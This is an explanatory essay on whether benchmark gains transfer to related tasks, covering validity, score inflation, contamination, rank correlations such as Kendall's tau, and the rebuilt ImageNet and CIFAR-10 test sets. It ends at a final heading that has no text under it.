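# Does progress on a benchmark predict progress on related tasks?

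## What a benchmark measures and what it is meant to predict

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed dataset with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models and track progress on a task. A model is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an exam question, and returns an answer. It learns to do this from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Benchmarks started to become the field's usual way of judging work in the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to grade the speech recognition projects it funded by their scores on shared recordings (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that chief executives now tell shareholders their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level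 multiple-choice questions.

Almost everyone who reads the score on those 14,042 questions wants to learn about some other dataset, task or real use, which is the score's target. A score can accurately measure performance on the benchmark and still predict performance on the target poorly.

### From a dataset to a table of models

MNIST, which Burges, Cortes and LeCun released in 1998, is a simple example of a benchmark. It consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. The training set has 60,000 images, which a model builder may use in any way. The other 10,000 form the test set, which the builder must not use until the model is finished. The builder then runs the model on the test images and reports its error rate on a public table, called the leaderboard. In February 1999, the error rates on LeCun's table ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier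 to 0.7% for the best neural network. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) puts the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

Researchers hold data back to catch overfitting. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. A program that stored all 60,000 training images with their labels would make no mistakes on them, but it might be unable to classify a new digit.

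Formally, the test score is an estimate. Write f for the model, xᵢ for the i-th test input, yᵢ for its correct answer, and ℓ for a rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The test error on n items is then

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it estimates the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over everything the same source of data could produce. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for reading the one as the other: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. How many is enough depends on the differences at stake. A model with a true error of 0.8% gets 80 of 10,000 digits wrong on average, but from one draw of 10,000 to another the count typically varies by about nine either way. A lead of 0.1 percentage points on MNIST is ten images.

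Language model benchmarks mostly no longer specify the training data. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, and whoever runs the test afterwards neither knows nor controls what that text included.

### Learning problems, tasks and two kinds of validity

*Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review by Liao, Taori and colleagues, provides most of the terms for describing how a benchmark can fail to predict its target. It draws on 107 papers that re-examined evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems, and it first distinguishes two things that researchers often call by the same name.

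A *learning problem* consists of a dataset and a metric. In ImageNet scored by top-1 accuracy, the dataset is a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the metric is the share of photographs for which the model's best guess matches the label. One could specify this learning problem completely without mentioning what the photographs show. A *task* is an abstract goal, usually stated in words, such as image classification. Tasks nest inside each other (telling dogs from cats is part of classifying animals, which is part of classifying images), and many learning problems can represent the same task. A *benchmark* is a learning problem that somebody presents as an indicator of progress on a task.

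The same score can be presented as evidence for a more or less ambitious claim. A follow-up paper, *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022), uses the example of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. A good SQuAD score may count as evidence of skill at finding answers in Wikipedia, at answering English questions, at reading comprehension, or at understanding language.

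ImageNet shows how much a dataset can differ from the plain meaning of its task. Of its 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. The ImageNet competition's metric counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could therefore answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" to a picture of a miniature schnauzer and be marked correct, while five sensible descriptions of a street scene with a dog in it could be marked wrong.

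Liao and colleagues derive two kinds of validity from this distinction. *Internal validity* concerns whether a comparison on a single learning problem measures what it is meant to measure, on that dataset and with that metric. It fails when researchers tune their own method more carefully than the older ones, or when they compute the metric in different ways. BLEU, a standard automatic score for machine translation, can change by as much as 1.8 points depending on settings that papers often leave out. At the time of the review, the best two systems on one well-known translation dataset were 0.14 points apart.

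*External validity* is the degree to which a result on one benchmark holds for other datasets and tasks. It can fail even when the measurement was sound. In one case from the review, models detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. However, most of the positive training images showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the models had learned to look for the drain. When researchers filtered out those images, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered clinically, which were untreated patients.

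The meaning of "external validity" varies somewhat between papers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses it only for whether test results generalise to real-world conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka use it for agreement between benchmarks, and have separate names for the further steps to the abstract task and to practical decisions. Liao and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover all of these.

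### How progress carries over

External validity raises two different questions about transfer, depending on whether one method or a whole line of methods is at issue.

*Algorithm transfer* concerns whether a new algorithm that beats an older one on one learning problem also beats a suitable older one on another. For example, ResNet is a design for image-recognition networks whose shortcut connections made much deeper networks practical. It outperformed the earlier VGG design on ImageNet, and this advantage transferred to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

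*Learning problem transfer* is the correlation between the performance of all algorithms on one learning problem and their performance on another. Researchers usually adapt each model to the second dataset before they score it there, so they are comparing designs and methods, and a trained model need not work unchanged on the new data. Algorithm transfer can fail even when learning problem transfer is strong, since a method that exploits a flaw in one dataset may gain nothing on another. Someone judging a single new result wants to know whether that algorithm will transfer, and can estimate the odds from how well earlier improvements carried over.

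Picture a chart with one dot per model, its score on problem A along the bottom and its score on problem B up the side. Liao and colleagues distinguish three shapes:

- **Progress carries over throughout.** The dots rise steadily from left to right, and every gain on A comes with a gain on B.
- **Progress levels off.** The dots rise at first and then flatten. Early gains on A carried over and recent ones do not.
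- **There is no relation.** The dots form a cloud, and a model's score on A is no guide to its score on B.

Levelling off is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose that an increase from 50 to 70 points on A brought 15 points on B, and an increase from 70 to 90 brought none. The two scores still correlate well across the whole history, because the weak early models score low on both. But the next gain on A, which is normally the one we want to predict from, is likely to bring no gain on B.

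The review's example of no relation is work by Ke and colleagues on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Training on ImageNet first helped models read the X-rays, but among models trained this way, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on CheXpert. So a dataset can help train models for a task even if accuracy on it doesn't help in choosing between them.

Liao and colleagues reasonably expect more transfer between learning problems with similar tasks, but this rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. The transformer, a network design that its inventors first tested on machine translation, later succeeded in speech recognition and image classification. Models that diagnose pneumonia from X-rays at one hospital may do worse at another, even though the task is identical and only the equipment and patients differ.

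### Three targets at increasing distance

"Does the score carry over?" has no answer until somebody names the target. Three are common, and handwritten digits illustrate all of them.

The nearest is *new data from the same source*, such as more digits by the same sort of writers, scanned and cropped in the same way. Textbooks mean only this by generalisation, and Hardt and Recht stress that it does not extend to data from elsewhere. Predicting performance even on this new data adds uncertainty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards institute NIST distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST tested 22 language models on benchmarks that included GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and found wider margins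 of error for generalized accuracy. The evidence can therefore show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The next case is *a different dataset for a related task*. The US Postal Service released a collection of 9,298 digits that poses the same problem as MNIST but is much harder, and some of its digits are illegible even to people. The two datasets can also differ much more than these do. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on a range of other language tasks. Models typically moved by six or seven places between the two rankings, and there was little overlap between the top three in each.

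The most distant target is practical use. A machine that sorts letters, for example, has to handle whatever mail arrives, and some of its errors do more harm than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss GraphCast, a weather model that beat an established operational forecasting system on several measures of the benchmark WeatherBench. Those measures tend to give too little weight to errors on storms and other rare events, and GraphCast's longer-range forecasts are smooth and blurry as a hedge against uncertainty. An energy company that plans around wind speeds therefore could not choose between the two systems from the benchmark scores alone.

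A benchmark can still be predictive when its tasks differ from the ones it is meant to predict. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models forecast the effects of changes in a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on their forecasts for changes that companies had actually made. The top five models were the same in both rankings, as were the bottom three.

### Why a score and its target come apart

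When a model does worse on the target than on the benchmark, the difference is score inflation. Overfitting, contamination and distribution shift can each cause it, and the drop alone is not enough to tell which did.

A test set can reveal overfitting to the training set, but not *adaptive overfitting*, which happens when developers test many versions of a model on the same test set and keep whichever scores best. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook described this as "training on the testing data". Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and take a test of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes were independent, the highest scorer would get about 83%, but only about 80% on new questions. Real models make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. Researchers have since measured what remains by rebuilding ImageNet's test set from new photographs.

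*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, and it can be accidental. Liao and colleagues cite a check of CIFAR-100, another set of tiny images, which found that 10% of the test pictures had duplicates in the training set. Performance fell by up to 14% in relative terms when the duplicates were removed. The surest defence for language models is to keep the test secret. NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

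*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the data in one test and the data in another. MNIST's handwritten digits came from two sources, a training set written by US Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two before splitting the data, so the standard score measures performance on more digits from the same mixture of writers. If they had kept the groups apart, the score would have measured how well models handle handwriting from a different group. With distribution shift, unlike the other two causes, the original score accurately measures performance on the benchmark's data, but the target's data are different.

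### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Scores often fall when the dataset changes while the order of the models stays put, so much of the evidence on transfer compares orders. A *rank correlation* expresses in one number, from −1 to 1, how far two orders agree. Kendall's tau, the simplest to compute, looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

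tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Four models might rank A, B, C, D on a benchmark and A, C, B, D on the target. They form six pairs.

| Pair | Ahead on the benchmark | Ahead on the target | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | yes |
| A and C | A | A | yes |
| A and D | A | A | yes |
| B and C | B | C | no |
| B and D | B | B | yes |
| C and D | C | C | yes |

Five pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if all four models lost 20 points on the target.

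The other common measure, Spearman's rho, is based on how many places each model moves between the rankings. In the example, B and C each move one place, and rho is 0.8. Values of rho and tau are therefore not interchangeable. *RehearsalBench* reports a rho of 0.92 between its two rankings. It also reports that the benchmark ranked the better forecaster higher in 89% of model pairs, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.78.

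A comparison of only a few models is weak evidence on either scale. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four agree with the benchmark at least as well as the order in the table, so a target unrelated to the benchmark would produce a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. A tau of 1 is also an unrealistic standard. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for data tables that contain text, estimates an expected tau of 0.86 between two separate benchmarks of 54 datasets each, drawn from the same population. At that tau, the two would disagree on 7% of model pairs even though they measure the same thing.

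## The argument and its assumptions

Scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, rose from around 50 in 2016 to over 95 within six years. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, contrasts such gains with failures of machine learning in practical use. Speech recognisers made far more errors for minority speakers, and home-pricing models made mistakes that cost nine-figure sums. Miller then tested whether progress on benchmarks leads to wider progress. On new data, scores dropped sharply for all kinds of models, but their ranking often stayed the same.

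If that is typical, benchmark scores can overstate how good the models are and still show which of them are better. The argument for learning from inflated scores has five steps:

1. A model's benchmark score is usually higher than its score on the target, partly because developers have tuned their models to the benchmark.
2. This inflation is small, or about the same for every model.
3. On datasets similar to the benchmark, the models have come out in nearly the same order.
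4. The target resembles those datasets, and developers made the new model in much the same way as its predecessors.
5. So if the new model beats its predecessors on the benchmark, it will probably beat them on the target too.

The conclusion is only probable, and it concerns which model is better, without saying by how much.

### When inflation changes the order

Write s for a model's benchmark score, t for its score on the target and b for its score inflation, all in percentage points. Then

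s = t + b

Here b covers everything that separates the two scores, whether adaptive overfitting, contamination or a difference in the data. It is negative if the target happens to be easier. For two models X and Y, the gap on the benchmark is

s(X) − s(Y) = [t(X) − t(Y)] + [b(X) − b(Y)]

If X and Y have the same inflation, whether it is one point or thirty, the last bracket is zero and the benchmark gap equals the target gap.

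Now suppose that X is the worse model, so that its real deficit is t(Y) − t(X). The benchmark puts X ahead of Y exactly when

b(X) − b(Y) > t(Y) − t(X)

In words, the benchmark misorders two models exactly when the worse one's extra inflation exceeds its real deficit. Five invented models show both outcomes.

| Model | Benchmark (s) | Target (t) | Inflation (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 15 |
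| B | 75 | 61 | 14 |
| C | 80 | 67 | 13 |
| D | 85 | 73 | 12 |
| E | 87 | 68 | 19 |

Models A to D all score at least 12 points lower on the target than on the benchmark, so D's 85% on the benchmark is a poor estimate of its target score. But the models rank in the same order on both, with each scoring five points higher than the last on the benchmark and six points higher on the target.

Model E then tops the benchmark with 87. Its score is inflated by seven points more than D's, and it is only five points worse than D on the target, so the benchmark ranks it above a better model. E still beats C on the target by one point. The benchmark misorders only D and E out of the ten possible pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.8. That is respectable agreement, but someone who used the benchmark to pick the best model would choose E instead of D.

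The condition implies that if inflation differs by at most r points between any two models, every benchmark lead larger than r is also a lead on the target. Among A to D, r is 3 and the smallest lead is 5, so their order is the same on the target. With E included, r is 7, so E's two-point lead may not hold on the target. Misordering is therefore most likely at the top of a mature leaderboard, where models may be within a point of each other. Models from different years may be 20 points apart, and inflation would have to differ by more than that to swap them.

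Inflation can also vary a great deal without changing the models' order, as long as it varies in step with the score. A to D lie on a straight line, t = 1.2s − 29. For E's score of 87, that line predicts 75.4 on the target, but E falls more than seven points short. So a pattern that fits all past models exactly may still not fit the next one.

Measured scores also vary by chance, so the worse of two models can score higher. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) calls this a "rank reversal" and gives three simplified examples in which common evaluation methods make it likely. Early in development, a reversal can lead a team to discard a useful feature and do all later work without it.

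Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, argue that rankings of methods are robust to "model-independent" distortions, which affect every model alike. A slight blur in every photograph of a test set might be close to model-independent. Contamination usually isn't, because it helps only the models whose training data included the questions.

### What the argument assumes

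The five steps rely on six assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. *Inflation is small, or about even across the models.* Evenness matters more than size, as the algebra shows.
2. *Somebody has checked the order on similar datasets.* For ImageNet, researchers have done so with a rebuilt test set and with *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset that deliberately differs from ImageNet. Without a check of this kind, even inflation is a guess.
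3. *The target resembles the datasets on which the order held.* Agreement between two collections of everyday photographs is weak evidence about chest X-rays.
4. *Developers prepared all the models equally for the test.* *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports substantial disagreement between the rankings on two question-answering benchmarks, which equal preparation brought into line.
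5. *Future gains come about as past ones did.* If developers change how they raise the score, the old relation between benchmark and target may no longer apply.
6. *The target's metric captures what is wanted.* A model can come first on the target dataset and still be the wrong one to use.

The assumption about future gains is hard to check in advance, because the evidence for it always concerns models that already exist. The software company JetBrains, for example, trained models on tasks from standard coding benchmarks. *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (JetBrains Research, 2026) reports that the models improved dramatically on the exact tasks they were trained on, but often did not improve on other benchmarks, or even on slightly different tasks in the same codebase. In the notation above, much of the rise in s was a rise in b. Even if earlier coding models had ranked identically on all of these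 tests, that would not have helped anyone predict this result.

In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon concludes from cases like these that a benchmark needs to be validated for each system it is used to test. The same score on the same test can support different conclusions about two systems if their developers optimised them differently. This requirement is stricter than the usual practice of validating a benchmark once and then applying it to every new model.

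How strict one needs to be depends partly on why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve performance only by raising that ability. Gains would then carry over however developers achieved them. If the pattern is "contingent", it could weaken as soon as developers' priorities changed.

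The assumption about metrics needs a separate check, because comparing two rankings cannot reveal a fault in a metric that both use. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures could reasonably be given more than one label, but the standard score counts only one as correct. A second dataset scored by the same rule could reproduce the ranking perfectly and still penalise the same kind of reasonable answer. Researchers have tried other metrics on ImageNet, and the order of the models largely held, but the gaps between models shrank when experts supplied every label that fitted each picture.

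### What a preserved order leaves out

Even if all six assumptions hold, the order of the models doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues quote an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. A classifier that identifies irises correctly 80% of the time might satisfy a botanist, but someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is safe to eat might need 99% or more. If two mushroom classifiers are both right about 80% of the time, knowing which is better doesn't help that person.

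The models' ranking also doesn't show how much they improve on the target task. Models A to D would keep their ranking, with a tau of 1, if their target scores were 55.0, 55.1, 55.2 and 55.3. The 15-point rise on the benchmark would then correspond to a rise of only 0.3 points on the target. Gains sometimes keep their relative size, as they did on *ImageNot*, but a rank correlation can't show this.

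*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to claims about the pace of AI. It argues that scores can loosely rank models and show when a model passes some milestone, but are a poor basis for saying that progress is slowing down or that models are "more than halfway" to superhuman coding. A rise from 40% to 50% looks the same on a chart as a rise from 80% to 90%, but the questions involved may differ greatly in difficulty.

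Near the maximum score, a benchmark can no longer even rank models. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) describes two models that both score 100% on a test, although rewording the questions affects one about 40 times as much as the other.

### Rankings as the product of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks benchmarks are useful mainly for their rankings. He begins his essay for the institute by pointing out that statisticians advise locking the test set away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. PapersWithCode lists more than 15,000 papers with results on the image dataset CIFAR-10 alone, and each paper may stand for many more unpublished attempts. By the statisticians' standards, hardly any of the results should have been trustworthy.

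Researchers later found that popular models ranked much the same on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and that ImageNet rankings carried over to many other datasets. The accuracies themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, researchers were wrong to read the scores as measurements of ability, but they could still use them to choose the better designs.

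Hardt does not extend this optimism to current language models, for two reasons. First, their training data are unknown, so a weaker model may score higher just because its training prepared it more for the test. Second, language model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task votes on the models. Voting theory then implies that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to changes that should not matter. For example, adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones, even though the strong models' answers have not changed.

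Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase would attribute the contrast to what each kind of test compares. In the ImageNet period, researchers mostly compared *methods*. They trained each design on the same data and asked which learned best, so most distortions affected all the entries alike. A language model leaderboard compares finished *models*, whose developers used different data and different amounts of computing power. In the talk *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, Salaudeen adds that model rankings are hard to interpret today because we know too little to say which method made a model better. A test of methods can identify the better one even if it is quite remote from practical use, but a test of a finished model can mislead badly unless it matches the intended use.

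Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar view of ImageNet through a more formal argument. They borrow from the theory of psychological testing, in which validity is a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test itself. Measurements support a conclusion only when combined with assumptions, and more ambitious conclusions require stronger assumptions. They distinguish five kinds of inference.

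| Inference | What someone concludes from a score or rank | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model's expected score or rank on more data from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come from one source, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | Its score or rank on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related datasets, and one metric is informative about others |
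| Conceptualization | Its score or rank on the abstract task | The problem, the data and the metric all represent the task properly |
| Predictability | The best that any model could do on the task | The models are diverse, the dataset is large, and it records the relevant facts |
| Decision | What to do on the strength of the score | The decision rule reflects what is at stake, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects |

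The conditional argument is an extrapolation inference about ranks. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that extrapolation from ImageNet fails for scores, which fall drastically after even small changes to the data, but succeeds for ranks, because models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to do better on other image benchmarks too. They describe the move from scores to ranks as constraining the inference until the evidence can support it. Computer vision researchers had wanted to make a stronger claim, that ImageNet error rates reflect error rates in image classification generally.

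Their framework also reveals a weakness in Paul's version of the argument. Paul holds that a claim about which method ranks higher requires only that the measurement give consistent results (reliability), while a claim about a model's capabilities requires that performance generalise beyond the benchmark's kind of data (validity). Paul therefore predicts that a variant of the benchmark that keeps the structure of the questions will preserve the ranking, while a variant that changes the structure will make scores collapse.

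The results fit the prediction. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, the rankings of models from the same cohort agreed with a tau above 0.9. Scores reached 93.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% on its successor, SWE-bench Pro, but the models kept the same ranking. The drop was far larger on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning puzzles, where scores fell from 84.6% on the second version to 0.37% on the third.

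But reliability is enough only for a ranking on the benchmark itself and on close variants of it. If Model E in the worked example scored 87 on every run, the benchmark would be perfectly reliable and would still consistently rank E above a better model. Concluding that the ranking holds on a different target also requires evidence that inflation is reasonably even across models, which is a question of validity. Paul's finding that the ranking held on SWE-bench Pro is evidence of this kind, so the data are more useful to the conditional argument than the slogan in the title suggests.

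### Benchmarks for general abilities

So far the target has been something one could in principle test, such as a second dataset. Raji and colleagues object to benchmarks that are meant to represent something much broader, like "language understanding" or "visual understanding". Their paper's title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

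They argue that any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place, and that its makers often choose the contents for convenience. GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, was for some years the standard test of general language understanding. Its creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals, and cut them to eight or nine. They chose mainly on practical criteria, such as whether licensing was a problem and whether existing models left enough room for improvement, and did not base the selection on a theory of what language understanding consists of. ImageNet is skewed geographically. A study of its 2011 version found that 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

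Raji and colleagues argue that a larger collection would not solve this. They accept that a model which does well throughout GLUE can generalise across its tasks, but deny that this amounts to a general understanding of language.

The objection limits the conditional argument to definite targets, such as questions on newspaper articles instead of Wikipedia. To check that models keep their order on a target, somebody has to measure them on it or on something like it. Nobody can do this for "language understanding", because there is no agreed list of tasks to sample from. If the order holds on a new dataset, the claim extends to similar datasets. The result may also make us more confident that the models differ in some broad ability, but it cannot establish that the ability covers everything its name suggests.

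Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often talking about different uses. In its account, the critics, with Raji and colleagues as the standard citation, attack the benchmark as a certificate, which proves that a model has reached some level. Researchers then defend it as a compass, which only has to show the direction of improvement. This argument has some merit, since Hardt concedes most of what the critics say about scores. However, Raji and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks work as a compass. They note that researchers in the 1960s used chess to measure progress towards artificial intelligence, and concentrated on searching ever deeper through possible moves at the expense of other problems and approaches. The programs got better at chess, but chess results alone could not show whether this was progress towards intelligence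 in general.

### Is a benchmark useful only if its gains generalise?

The conditional argument gives a *sufficient* reason for taking benchmark progress seriously. The stronger claim, that a benchmark is useful *only if* its gains carry over to something else, is false in general but roughly right for benchmarks that exist purely to compare algorithms. Nobody needs another classifier of ImageNet's dog breeds for its own sake, and Liao and colleagues write that such research assumes its gains will bring improvement on similar real problems.

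Some benchmarks are themselves the practical task. Raji and colleagues trace benchmarking back to the purchase of computers. From 1962 the Standard EDP Reports compared machines on sample jobs for buyers, and by 1976 the US government was using benchmark programs in its procurement. If the sample job is the buyer's own payroll run, the buyer benefits directly from a faster time. A list of unsolved mathematical problems is an even clearer case, because each correct solution is worth having even if the model can do nothing else. More often, progress on a practical benchmark is useful only if it generalises in a limited way. Netflix ran a public competition from 2006 to 2009 to improve its film recommendations, and it was interested in films that its customers had yet to rate. The gains had to carry over to new data from the same source, but not to other tasks.

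Regression tests are useful for a different reason. In software, a regression test is a fixed set of cases that a program already handles correctly, which developers run again after every change to check that they haven't broken anything. The developer compares a system with its earlier version and looks for losses, so there may be no gain to generalise. Inflated scores matter less too, but they still matter, because a model that had memorised the answers might keep passing after it had lost the ability being tested.

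A low benchmark score can also be informative when a high one is not. If b is zero or positive, then t is at most s, so a low benchmark score limits how high the target score can be. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports, for example, that DARPA's first speech recognition benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI systems could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. The result helped bring on a long decline in interest and funding.

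Freiesleben and Zezulka examine a more recent case, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Sociologists had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years and invited researchers to predict how the children were doing at age 15, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. The organisers scored 160 submissions on data they had not yet released. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would be laid off.

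The challenge was nearly useless for ranking methods. When researchers redrew the test sample, the winner at predicting school grades changed more than half the time. The challenge was valuable because it showed that every team predicted badly, including those with the most complex models. This mattered to governments that use similar predictions to allocate help.

It is still unclear how far the failure generalises. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, chosen because the predictions of their grades had been inaccurate. One child had done better than predicted because of a strong support network outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. They reject the broader conclusion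 that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

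## Checking for overfitting with a fresh test set

Researchers can measure whether score inflation is small and similar across models. They build a second test the same way as the first, run existing models on it, and compare the models' scores and rankings on the two tests. Because these models predate the second test, nobody can have tuned them to its pictures or questions.

The hard part is making the new test equivalent to the old one, because lower scores could come from harder questions rather than overfitting. Ideally, a benchmark's creators would collect twice as much test data as they needed, split it at random and keep half of it private for some years. No such private half seems to exist for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets by following the original creators' procedures as closely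 as possible.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The team took new pictures from the same sources as the originals. CIFAR-10's pictures came from a larger collection called Tiny Images, so the team drew new ones from there and matched the mix of keywords within each class. ImageNet's pictures came from searches of the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team searched Flickr again and kept only photographs uploaded in about the same years, because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed a good deal since then.

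Search results include many irrelevant pictures, which the team had to remove. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did this, as student labellers had for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and closely followed the original instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures and ticked those that showed the named object. At least ten workers judged every picture, and the share of them who ticked it is the picture's *selection frequency*.

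The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet (ten per class), enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point. The team kept the sets small compared with the full datasets in case the original creators had already taken the easier pictures and left mostly hard ones.

### Three reasons for a lower score

Write A for accuracy, S for the original test set and S′ for the new one. D and D′ are the sources behind them, meaning all the pictures that each round of collecting and labelling could have produced. The drop in accuracy then splits into three parts:

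A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, due to adaptive overfitting. The second is the *distribution gap*, due to distribution shift between the two rounds of collection. The third is the *generalisation gap*, due to chance in which pictures ended up in S′. With 10,000 pictures, chance should rarely move a score by more than one point and almost never by more than two.

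One model's drop isn't enough to separate the other two gaps, so Recht and colleagues tested more than 30 models on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet, from about a decade of research. Developers tend to build on whatever scored well on S before, so later models should be more closely adapted to it. If adaptation caused the drop, later models should lose more points, and a chart of new scores against old ones should flatten at the high end.

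Accuracy fell on fresh test sets, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Original place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model (a PyramidNet) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
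| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet ranked first on the old ImageNet images. The model that ranked first on the new images had been fourth on the old ones, only 0.4 points behind PNASNet. Both models scored 72.2% on the new images when rounded to one decimal place.

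On both tests the dots fell close to a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is the number of points gained on the new set for each point gained on the original. Both slopes are above 1 (95% intervals 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19). If 40% of every gain had come from adapting to the original images, the slope would have been about 0.6. The better models, which were mostly the later ones, lost fewer points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause of the drop.

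They add that adaptation might still have caused every model's score to drop by about the same number of points, which would leave both the slope and the ranking unchanged.

A slope above 1 can also arise just because the new pictures are harder. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which every picture has a difficulty, every network has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If the average difficulty rises by a fixed amount, a network that scored 90% might fall to 78%, and one that scored 97.7% to 93.3%. The better network's lead would grow from about 8 points to 15, although neither network has overfitted. The effect is strongest near the maximum score, where most of the CIFAR-10 models were. A small adaptivity gap could therefore have grown over the years without pulling the slope below 1.

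### How the choice of pictures lowered the scores

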